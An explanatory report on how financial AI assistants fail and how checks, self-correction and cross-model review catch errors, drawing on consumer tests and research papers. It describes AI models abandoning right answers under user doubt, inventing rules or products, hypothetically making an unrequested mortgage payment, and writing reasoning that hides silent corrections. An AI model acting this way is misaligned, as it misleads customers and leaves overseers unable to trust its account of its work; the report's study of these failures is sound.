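# How financial AI assistants can be checked for unsafe or wrong output

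## What can go wrong in a financial assistant's answer?

A financial assistant is a system built on a large language model that answers money questions, drafts advice or takes financial actions for a customer or a member of staff. A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot all work this way. Many such systems can also search the web or use separate software for calculations, but they still write the customer's answer by prediction, and a wrong answer is as fluent as a right one.

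The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, and 17% said they relied on AI for financial advice.

### Three kinds of assistant

The simplest assistants explain terms or answer general questions, and the customer decides what to do next. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, piloted one with instructions to explain jargon as if to an eight-year-old and never to give financial advice. Even an assistant this limited can mislead. One explanation compared the growth of money over time to replanting crops, but according to the FCA's research note, money does not build up at a comparable rate or by a comparable process.

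A second kind of assistant drafts advice for a person to approve. In UK advice firms, the draft is often a suitability report, which explains to a client why a recommendation fits their circumstances. The third kind acts on accounts by paying bills, moving savings or placing trades. Born2Invest describes a contest in which six models traded cryptocurrency by themselves on the Hyperliquid exchange. Gemini and Qwen3-Max apparently underestimated the exchange's fees, which added well over $1,000 in costs.

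The same mistake does more harm as an assistant moves from informing to acting. In 2025 Which? planted an error in a question to several chatbots, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a tax-free UK savings or investment account, and a person could pay at most £20,000 a year into ISAs. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

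A customer who reads the bad answer still has to open the accounts and pay the money in, and may learn of the limit while doing so. If the answer is a draft for an adviser, the adviser will probably spot the mistake, because advisers know the ISA limit well. A subtler error that the adviser misses becomes the firm's own recommendation, and a fault in the drafting system can affect hundreds of client files before anyone notices. Buckley, in *How not to fall for the AI plausibility trap*, warns that a single review of past business can cost a firm more than the technology that made the review necessary. An assistant with access to the account could have paid in £25,000 before anyone read the answer, leaving the customer to correct a breach of the tax rules. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, advises using current models for orientation rather than execution, according to MIT CSAIL, the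 university's computer science and AI laboratory.

### Six kinds of failure

Wrong arithmetic is the most familiar error. For example, an assistant might correctly choose to multiply a payment of £193.33 by 60 but write £11,959.80 instead of £11,599.80. Newer models make fewer of these errors. Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) describes a follow-up study which found that the later of two ChatGPT versions, both now old, was better at arithmetic but posed the same financial risks.

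An assistant can do all the arithmetic correctly and still give a wrong answer if it uses the wrong formula or convention, because it has then calculated something other than what the contract requires. The loan in the next part is an example.

Which? found outdated and invented facts several times in a later test that covered only money questions. When researchers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

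Advice can be accurate and still be unsuitable for the client. Buckley suggests testing a drafting assistant on a client who can bear little loss and wants to preserve capital over three years. A report that recommends a portfolio of shares to that client fails, even if it describes each fund accurately. Advice can also be unsuitable for whole groups of customers. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that researchers concluded AI suggested riskier moves for men than for women.

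Often the assistant lacks a fact about the customer and assumes one instead of asking. Which? asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions without saying that the customer lived in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited US websites. UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. Asking where the customer lived would have resolved this. Chatbots do sometimes ask for missing facts. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity all requested the salary and the deposit. The customers who most need these questions may be the least likely to volunteer the facts. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which people with low financial literacy wrote questions that conveyed less information.

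The last problem is unauthorised action, which can occur only if the assistant has the power to act. For example, a customer asks what would happen if she paid £2,000 off her mortgage, and the assistant makes the payment. This is wrong even if the calculation is correct and the payment is a good idea, because she had not agreed to it.

Several of these failures can occur in a single task. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), who work for Spain's securities regulator, had four chatbots score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. They found misunderstood financial concepts, outdated data and invented data in the answers.

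### A loan with sound arithmetic and the wrong answer

A customer borrows £10,000 over 60 months at a nominal 6% a year, compounded monthly, and asks what the monthly payment will be. The phrase "nominal 6%, compounded monthly" means that the lender charges a twelfth of 6%, or 0.5%, each month on whatever the customer still owes. Write P for the sum borrowed, r for the monthly rate and n for the number of payments. The level payment that exactly clears the debt is:

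payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) = 10,000 × 0.005 ÷ (1 − 1.005^−60) = £193.33

In the first month the interest is £50, so £143.33 of the payment reduces the debt. In the second month the lender charges interest on £9,856.67, which comes to £49.28. The interest keeps shrinking and adds up to about £1,600 over the five years.

Now suppose the assistant treats the 6% as flat interest, which is charged each year on the original sum no matter how much the customer has repaid. Five years at £600 a year adds £3,000 in interest, so the customer would repay £13,000 in total, or £216.67 a month for 60 months. The arithmetic is correct, but the assistant has used the wrong interest convention, so its answer overstates the payment by £23.34 a month and the total cost by about £1,400.

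The mistake is hard to spot by reading the answer. Flat interest is a real convention, the working is tidy, and £216.67 is a believable payment on a loan of this size. Redoing the sums gives the same result. But a loan that cost £216.67 a month would have a nominal rate of about 10.8%, so a customer comparing offers could turn down the 6% loan for a more expensive one. The reverse mistake is also harmful. If the contract specified flat interest and an assistant set up a standing order for £193.33, the customer would underpay by £23.34 every month and fall into arrears.

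### What tests of public chatbots have found

The largest of the recent tests, Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), put 121 money questions to 18 models. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the testers ran each question five times, collected more than 10,000 answers and left one retired model out of the headline figures. The other 17 models failed 57% of the time. They failed 88% of the time on hard questions, where several tax rules interact and the figures have to be exact, and 46% of the time even on the easiest questions, which involve no calculation. The best performer, the paid model Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning setting, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% of the time on the hard questions.

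According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, an experienced paraplanner (a specialist who researches and writes up advice for financial advisers) ran the test, and an answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. Many of the 57% of answers that failed therefore did so because they left something out. A missing figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4% of the failures, other incomplete answers for 37.1%, invented rules for 6.1% and outdated guidance for 2.3%. Out of every 100 answers, roughly 32 failed because something was missing and three or four because of an invented rule.

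So the headline does not mean that most of the answers contained a false statement. But some of the omissions were serious. One free model advised paying off the debts with the highest interest first and did not mention rent or council tax, where arrears can have far worse consequences in the UK. The invented claims could also be expensive. A student was told that her loan repayments would stop if she left the UK for good, but Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* points out that moving abroad could raise them.

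Saturn benefits when public chatbots score poorly, because it sells AI tools to more than 750 advice firms. In *Saturn co-founder*, Nazir quotes its co-founder Amal Jolly arguing for AI tools backed by human compliance expertise. Still, the test has the most questions and the only reported repeat runs among these consumer tests, so it is the best of them for estimating how often a public chatbot falls short of a professional's standard.

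Which? sells money guidance by subscription, so it competes slightly with free chatbots, but it has no AI product to promote. Its September 2025 test used 40 questions on four subjects, including money, to compare six tools. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The later test used 15 money questions and the free versions of five tools. Experts marked every answer out of 20 on each of five criteria, and average accuracy scores ranged from 58% (ChatGPT and Perplexity) to 67% (Gemini). Because these are averages, 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own testing with search switched on gave different results. Perplexity ranked first overall in the first test but joint last for accuracy in the second, which is reason enough not to rely much on the rankings.

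PsyFi Money, which Raconteur describes as a financial comparison and research site, tested six tools on cryptocurrency only. Its business, too, depends on people looking beyond chatbots. Greenberg's *Brits Turn to AI Chatbots for Financial Advice* gives the scores but not the number of advice questions. The most alarming result is a single answer in which Claude described the exchange Binance as registered with the FCA, although Binance had been under orders since 2021 to cease regulated activities in the UK. PsyFi Money also reports that every tool gave wrong prices for at least 45 of 50 coins, yet Perplexity supplied no prices at all. Grok's prices were on average only 0.48% away from the market, while Gemini's were 765% away, so a count that treats their errors alike is a weak measure of harm. The overall ranking is also a weak measure of harm, as Grok came last with 16 out of 100, partly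 because of its jargon.

Models do much better on problems with one correct answer. AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*, from an industry analyst's site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 90% on 238 hard finance problems. A study described by MIT Sloan suggests that models can also give useful advice when ordinary people write the questions. In the study, 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for spending and investing advice to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers simulated people following the advice from age 22 to 89. The advice broadly matched what economic theory recommends over a lifetime, though it dealt poorly with shocks such as unemployment. These results do not contradict Saturn's, because advice that is sound on average over a working life can still get this year's pension deadline wrong.

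Saturn's most troublesome finding for anyone designing checks is that the wrong answers sounded like the right ones. The models' answers also rarely included a warning that a question might be beyond the model's ability.

### Counting a check's mistakes

A silent error is a wrong answer given with no sign that it is wrong. A check is meant to stop such answers, but it can also pass an output it should have stopped, which is a false acceptance, or stop an acceptable one, which is a false alarm. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers instead of withholding an answer or asking for more information.

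Suppose an assistant drafts answers to 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The system then checks every draft and withholds any that fail.

| Draft answer | Check passes it | Check stops it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 760 | 40 (false alarms) | 800 |
| Wrong | 50 (false acceptances) | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the false alarm rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%. Coverage is 81%. If the 50 wrong answers go out with no warning, they are all silent errors and make up about 6% of what customers receive. Without the check, coverage would have been 100% and customers would have received 200 silent errors.

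Judging a check requires at least two of these figures, since a check that stops every answer has no false acceptances but also no coverage. The quality of the assistant's drafts matters as well. If a better assistant gets only 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, the same check, with the same two rates, will stop 15 wrong answers and 49 right ones. About three-quarters of its stops will be false alarms, and the staff who look into them may start approving stopped answers without reviewing them properly.

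Six families of check are available to a firm:

- In a self-check, the model that produced the answer also judges it.
- In a cross-model check, a different model reviews the answer.
- A confidence measure estimates how likely an answer is to be right, so that the system can withhold the doubtful ones.
- A code check applies a fixed rule or calculation in ordinary software that the model cannot override, and it can compare the answer with account records or official rates.
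- A filter screens a question, an answer or a proposed action for prohibited or risky content.
- In human review, a person approves, changes or rejects an output before or after it takes effect.

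## Can a model find and correct its own mistakes?

The simplest way to check an answer is to ask the assistant to look at it again. In self-verification, the model only accepts or rejects its answer. In self-correction, it reviews and rewrites the answer without outside information. Experiments on 2023 models found that self-correction often made answers worse. Newer models gain more from it, mainly on problems where a proposed answer is easy to test, but answers to many financial questions are not easy to test.

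### Answer, critique, rewrite

Self-correction usually takes three steps. The model answers the question, is prompted to review its answer and report any problems, and is then prompted to answer again using the critique. It generates all three texts by prediction, and the only new text it has when rewriting the answer is its own critique.

Suppose an assistant multiplies £193.33 by 60 and writes £11,959.80. If it redoes the calculation when asked and gets £11,599.80, it has corrected itself. If a calculator returns £11,599.80 and the assistant then changes its answer, it has used outside feedback. A search result with the current tax rate and an error message from a program that failed to run are also outside feedback.

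Researchers have used the name "self-correction" both when a model finds its own mistakes and when it responds to outside feedback, so interpreting a study requires knowing where the feedback came from. An experiment in which a model repairs its program after an error message shows that the model can use error messages, but not that it would have noticed the fault unaided.

A score after review also mixes two effects, because a review can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Write p for the share of answers that are right at first, c for the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and d for the share of right answers that it spoils:

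accuracy after review = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × c

A review helps only if (1 − p) × c is larger than p × d, where p is the share of draft answers that are right, c is the share of wrong answers the review repairs, and d is the share of right answers it spoils. If an assistant drafts 1,000 answers and gets 200 wrong, a review that repairs 30% of the wrong answers fixes 60. It improves the total only if it spoils fewer than 60 (7.5%) of the 800 right answers. A more accurate assistant needs a more careful review because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. With 20 wrong answers, the same review repairs only six, so spoiling seven of the 980 right answers makes the result worse.

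When a model rewrites a right answer into a wrong one, the customer sees only the wrong version and may not notice the error. Self-verification avoids this harm because a model that wrongly rejects a right answer only raises a false alarm, which lowers coverage but misleads nobody.

### Early results

Several research groups reported in 2023 that models improved their reasoning by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these gains to the use of correct answers, which a working system would not have. The earlier experimenters had compared each of the model's answers with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as the two matched. The model therefore had no chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and each further round of review in effect signalled that its last answer was wrong.

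Huang and colleagues ran the reviews with and without this help. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 school maths problems and 1,221 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, and GPT-4 on a random 200 from each set. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With reviews stopped at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
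| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than it corrected a mistake. Its accuracy on everyday knowledge probably collapsed because the wrong options in that test are often loosely relevant to the question. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems nudged it towards choosing a different option.

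The drop in accuracy varied a lot between models. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the maths problems. GPT-4-Turbo started at 91.5% and scored between 90.0% and 91.0% after two rounds, depending on the wording of the review instruction. That is a loss of one to three answers out of 200, so the reviews did little harm to GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy but didn't improve it.

Some reported gains from self-correction also came from poor first instructions. In one earlier experiment, models had to write text using a set of required words, and self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. But the review instruction explained the task better than the original one. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first instruction, the model scored 81.8 without review and 75.1 after self-correction. A firm that has a list of things every answer must contain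 should therefore put it in the first instruction before adding a review step.

An unaided review can fail because the model doesn't find a mistake or because it can't fix one. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two skills separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words or following objects as they change places, and recorded where the first mistake, if any, came in each. Five models then had to name the faulty step or say there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right for 52.87% of the solutions. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were on the four kinds of puzzle they marked.

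The models' weak point was finding the mistake. When the researchers supplied its true location, performance rose on all five kinds of puzzle. Most of the models were checking another model's work, though, so the experiment measures skill at finding mistakes in general more than skill at self-checking. Only PaLM 2 checked its own solutions, and it found at most about 25% of the mistakes.

Tyen and colleagues found that models asked about every step separately also objected to more of the solutions that were sound. They suggest that each extra question gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. A firm that adds review questions one after another can expect the same problem.

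In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024. They found that models generally revised their answers well when given reliable feedback, but seldom produced reliable feedback on their own answers. They found no convincing evidence that models could correct their own mistakes on general tasks through prompting alone.

Buyers can use their standard for a fair test, which requires the first answer to be the best the model could give with the information available to the reviewer. If an assistant searches the web only when it reviews an answer, part of the improvement comes from the search, which it could have done before answering. The product may still be worth buying, but the improvement does not show that the model can find its own mistakes.

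Kamoi and colleagues identified exceptions. A model can review its own work when the task splits into parts that are easy to check separately. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each person's birthplace in turn. Reliable outside tools also help, as does further training on large collections of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples.

### When a customer asks "are you sure?"

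A customer can also prompt a model to recheck its answer by doubting it. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) simulated this in the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*. Ten models answered questions from seven sets, including science, law and logical fallacies, and a simulated user then challenged each answer without giving a reason. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

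Every model was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, so the challenges gave some information about which answers were doubtful. Accuracy still fell because most of the first answers were right. GPT-4, for example, got about 88% right at first, then abandoned 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Even if it corrected every wrong answer it abandoned, it would lose about 92 right answers per 1,000 and gain about 35, so its accuracy would fall by nearly six percentage points.

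The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The second expresses more disagreement but gives no more evidence about the question. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. Laban and colleagues used extra training to reduce the loss by 60% in one open model.

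These models are now old, and the best of them were fairly steady. GPT-4 changed only 12.8% of its answers. The experiment also tests how a model responds to outside pressure, which is different from a review the system runs by itself. Still, it suggests that if a financial assistant withdraws a figure because a customer seems doubtful, the withdrawal is weak evidence that the figure was wrong.

### Why a model misses its own errors

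The simplest explanation for why a model misses its own mistakes is that it lacks the knowledge to recognize them. A model that learned a capital gains tax rate before the rate changed will check its answer against the old rate and find nothing wrong, even if it is told to be careful.

But models also miss errors that they have the knowledge to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by placing the same wrong statement, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to correct it in its own reply too.

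The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 maths solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions in which models had made genuine errors. Tsui calls the difference between the two positions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

The blind spot is the percentage drop in a model's correction rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models (models whose files anyone can download). At that average, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would correct only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long working before it answers. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5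 Haiku.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, which tested nine models on 30 cases in each of 12 combinations of model and subject. They left a wrong claim in the model's working and asked for a review. They then repeated the claim, word for word, as a message from the user, a result from a software tool or an entry in the system's memory. GPT-4o explicitly rejected the claim in 40% of cases when the claim appeared only in the model's own working, and in 90% when the user also appeared to make it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 53% and 93%.

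Showing a model its draft as if someone else had written it is easy, but it is a weaker remedy than it appears from these numbers. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, and the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the relabelling did more to make the models point out errors than to improve their accuracy. The experimenters also showed the model the one wrong claim, so it didn't have to find the error, the step that Tyen and colleagues found hardest. A firm can relabel a whole draft by pasting it into a fresh conversation, but it doesn't know which sentence to single out.

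Anchoring may partly explain why it matters who appears to have written a sentence. A model predicts what is likely to come next, and a confident statement in an answer is usually followed by text that agrees with it. Once the assistant has written that a loan carries flat interest, it is more likely to go on to calculate flat interest than to start again.

Training data probably strengthens the habit. Tsui counted phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in collections of example answers that developers use to train assistants. The typical example contained none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, so the training data contains few examples of a writer noticing a mistake halfway through. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections, its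 blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the erroneous text was even simpler and had a larger effect, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average with no training. The open model Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, recovered from 11.7% of the errors without the added word and 86.8% with it.

But every item in these tests contained an error, so they did not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer. A live assistant would have to add the word to right and wrong answers alike, and the results of Huang and colleagues give good reason to worry that it would change some of the right ones.

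Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in ordinary use, in maths and in factual answers, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they already contained the knowledge needed to fix at least that share. The test cannot show whether the remaining errors came from missing knowledge or something else. The 4.3% to 10.8% range is a far better guide than the 64.5% to how much a relabelled review would help a real assistant.

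### Do more accurate models correct more of their errors?

In a small comparison, Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that better models were worse at correcting their own mistakes, and called this the accuracy-correction paradox. Three models attempted 500 of the more complicated problems from the school maths set that Huang and colleagues used. Li then gave each model its wrong answers back, first to judge and then, separately, to correct.

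| Model | Right first time | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |

The ranking in the last column is uncertain. DeepSeek-Chat repaired five of 30 errors, and the statistical range around that result, 6% to 35%, includes the other two models' results. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a more accurate model must also repair a larger share of its errors.

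Li's explanation is that a strong model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it still makes are deeper. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. Most of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. The idea is plausible, and it matters for finance, where using the wrong convention is a mistake of this deeper kind. But the evidence is thin, because the models themselves sorted the errors into types, and a model that misunderstood a problem may also misdescribe its error.

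The models' ability to recognise errors was fairly separate from their ability to correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected 29% when asked to, apparently because simply solving a problem again sometimes gives a better answer. GPT-3.5's high recognition rate may overstate its ability to recognise errors, because Li tested recognition only on wrong answers, and a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

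The same design doesn't measure how often a review spoils right answers, but the earlier formula gives the rate at which this would cancel the repairs. For DeepSeek-Chat, spoiling five of its 470 right answers, or about 1.1%, would cancel its five repairs. For GPT-3.5, it would take 45 of 332, or nearly 14%. So even if the two models repaired errors equally well, a firm using the more accurate one would have fewer errors to fix through routine review and more right answers at risk.

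Li also let the models check their answers and try again for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 repaired 68% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 61%, and DeepSeek-Chat 20%. These figures use the best result across the rounds, so they overstate how well the method would work in a live system, which has no way to determine when to stop.

In a further test, each model guessed where its mistake was and then used the guess as a hint. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from five to eight. The other two did much worse with the hints. This fits Tyen and colleagues' finding that telling a model the true location of its mistake helps, since a wrong guess sends the model to the wrong place.

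### Where a second look helps

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for self-correction. The researchers gave five models puzzles, reasoning questions and word games, and let each model revise its answers without outside help. The clearest gains came on SAT, a logic problem in which the solver must find true or false values that make a long formula true. Finding the values is hard, but anyone can check a proposed set by substituting it into the formula.

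After one revision, Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65% on this problem, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 61% to 83%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 79% to 93%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the questions.

All five models also improved on the open-answer questions in a set of hard reasoning problems, but results on the multiple-choice questions were mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of the multiple-choice questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 13.25%, so revision left it slightly less accurate. In a word game where it had to invent clues for a partner, the same model replaced its clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell. A model that changes nearly every answer on review is not judging the first answer, and a firm can look for that pattern in its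 own logs without knowing which answers were right.

Stav and colleagues then had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers to each type of reasoning question. Revision tended to help more on the types rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). On types that needed little reasoning and were hard to check, such as recommending a film, it made no difference or made results worse. The ratings are models' opinions, but the pattern agrees with the exceptions that Kamoi and colleagues listed two years earlier. It also helps explain why these results look so much better than those of Huang and colleagues, although the newer models must account for some of the difference.

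Stav and colleagues compared the revised answers with the first answers, but the revised answers took two or three times as many model calls. They did not test whether using the same number of calls another way, such as answering several times and taking the most common result, would have improved the answers more.

The other strong argument for self-correction is that developers can train models to do it. Reasoning models already pause in their working to go back to steps that may be wrong. Tsui found that these models had a small blind spot and in some cases a negative one, meaning that they recovered from errors in their own text slightly more often than from errors in the user's. Chen and colleagues also point to recent work that teaches self-correction directly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results during training.

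A firm that chooses a reasoning model may therefore get much of the benefit of a review step before adding one. That would fit the smaller gain of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which improved from 81% to 82% on the open reasoning questions. Reasoning models can still make many errors, though. The best performer in Saturn's test of money questions was a model in its reasoning setting, and it failed 39% of the time.

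Reasoning models can also repair an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false sums into the working of four open models. In one case they inserted 3 + 4 = 6, and the model carried the mistake through to a total of $20 but then gave the correct answer, $18. The three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family repaired the error without mentioning it in 55% to 78% of the school maths problems, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected itself openly much more often.

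To check whether the models had simply memorised the answers, the researchers tested them on new, unpublished problems, and the effect persisted. It also persisted when they hid the question and left the model only the corrupted working. They conclude that the models have some internal way of detecting errors that does not show in the text.

The effect almost disappears when the errors arise naturally. When Phan and colleagues let the models work undisturbed on the school maths problems, the smallest DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its working on 17.5% of the questions. It recovered in its final answer on 1.9% of all questions, or about one in nine of the faulty cases. The other three models recovered on fewer than 1% of the questions. A planted false sum may be easier for a model to detect than a mistake that follows from its own reading of the problem.

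This makes the model's written reasoning a poor record for a compliance team. The answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong, and the model may have corrected a mistake without showing the correction in the text.

The newest models in these experiments are Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no self-correction tests of later flagship models such as Claude Opus 5. Those models may well do better, but a firm that uses one would have to measure this itself, on both right and wrong answers. The experiments also mostly used school maths, puzzles and general knowledge, so applying their results to financial advice involves some guesswork.

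### A second look at the loan

The customer in the earlier example borrows £10,000 over 60 months at a nominal 6% a year, compounded monthly, and the correct payment is £193.33. If the assistant finds that figure but wrongly gives the total repaid as £11,959.80, it has a fair chance of catching the error when it checks its answer, because it can multiply and may well get a different result the second time. If the customer asked for the total and the assistant left it out, it could also catch the omission by comparing its answer with the question.

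Suppose the assistant has treated the 6% as flat interest and quoted £216.67. If asked to check its working, it will find no arithmetic errors, because the mistake is in how it read the question. A review that starts from the same reading will confirm the wrong figure.

A loan payment can be tested in much the same way as substituting values into a formula. The reviewer starts with £10,000, adds 0.5% interest each month, subtracts the payment and sees when the debt reaches zero. With payments of £193.33, that takes 60 months. With £216.67, the customer clears the debt in month 53, seven months early, so the payment must be too high. But the test exposes the error only if the reviewer charges interest on the remaining balance. A model that still uses flat interest will start from £13,000, the loan plus five years of flat interest, subtract £216.67 sixty times, reach zero in month 60 and miss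 the error.

A more specific instruction would be more likely to work. The firm could tell the assistant to quote the words in the question that set the interest convention, here "compounded monthly", before it calculates anything. But to write that instruction, someone must already have worked out where the assistant is likely to go wrong, which is the hard part of the review. The instruction will also do more good before the first answer than after it.

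If the customer had written only "a 6% loan", no review could show whether the answer was right, because neither the question nor the model's training contains the terms of the contract. The assistant would have to ask for them. It should also ask if it has correctly answered £193.33 and the customer objects that the lender quoted £216.67. The lender may be charging flat interest or a higher rate, and the loan agreement will show which. A model that behaves like those in the FlipFlop experiment might apologise and adopt the customer's figure without asking to see the agreement.

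## Does a different model check better than the same one?

An assistant that has mistaken the loan for a flat-interest one will probably repeat the mistake when it reviews its answer. A different model might read the question correctly, so it may be a better checker. The experiments mostly support using a different model, but the advantage can disappear when that model is weak, and even good models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

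### How much a check improves the answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit of a check by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Two checkers each accept 98% of the right answers, but one accepts 70% of the wrong answers and the stricter one accepts only 30%.

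| | Accepts 70% of wrong answers | Accepts 30% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 882 | 882 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70 | 30 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| Verifier gain | 2.6 points | 6.7 points |
| Verdicts that are correct | 91.2% | 95.2% |

The last row is the figure a vendor is most likely to advertise, but it is not very informative. A checker that accepted every answer would give the correct verdict 90% of the time but have a gain of zero. The gain is positive only if the checker accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

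The gain also depends on how accurate the assistant already is. Here it cannot exceed 10 points, because 90% of the answers are right before checking. A less accurate assistant has much more room to improve. In *FormaFin* (2026), a small model too inaccurate for any firm to use answered only 24.1% of financial questions correctly. Of its answers that passed a check against another model's formulas, 99.0% were correct, a gain of about 75 points.

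Coverage also matters, because a checker can raise its gain by accepting only the safest answers. In an extreme case, one model in *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests how well models find errors in financial statements, flagged almost everything as an error.

Lu and colleagues considered a system that keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one. They tested 144 pairings of model and checker, allowing up to ten attempts per question, and the verifier gain predicted the improvement well. If a bank instead passes rejected answers to staff, the gain describes the answers that go out without a person seeing them.

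### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, covering Sudoku, logic, competition maths, general knowledge and social science. They grouped the models into families, such as the different sizes of Llama 3. Each checker saw a problem and a proposed answer, wrote out its reasoning, then judged the answer correct or incorrect. The main comparison used the 21 models that had received further training after learning to predict text.

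Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, slightly more when it checked other models in its family, and most when it checked models from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. So a firm that uses the same model as both assistant and checker may get less from the check after upgrading that model.

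The researchers link this partly to similarity. They measured how similar the models' written solutions were and found that a checker accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled its own.

Their other explanation is that reasoning models already check themselves while solving a problem. They searched the models' working for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A separate self-check helped the older families but barely helped Qwen3 and DeepSeek. A model that misses an error in one check will often miss it again in the next.

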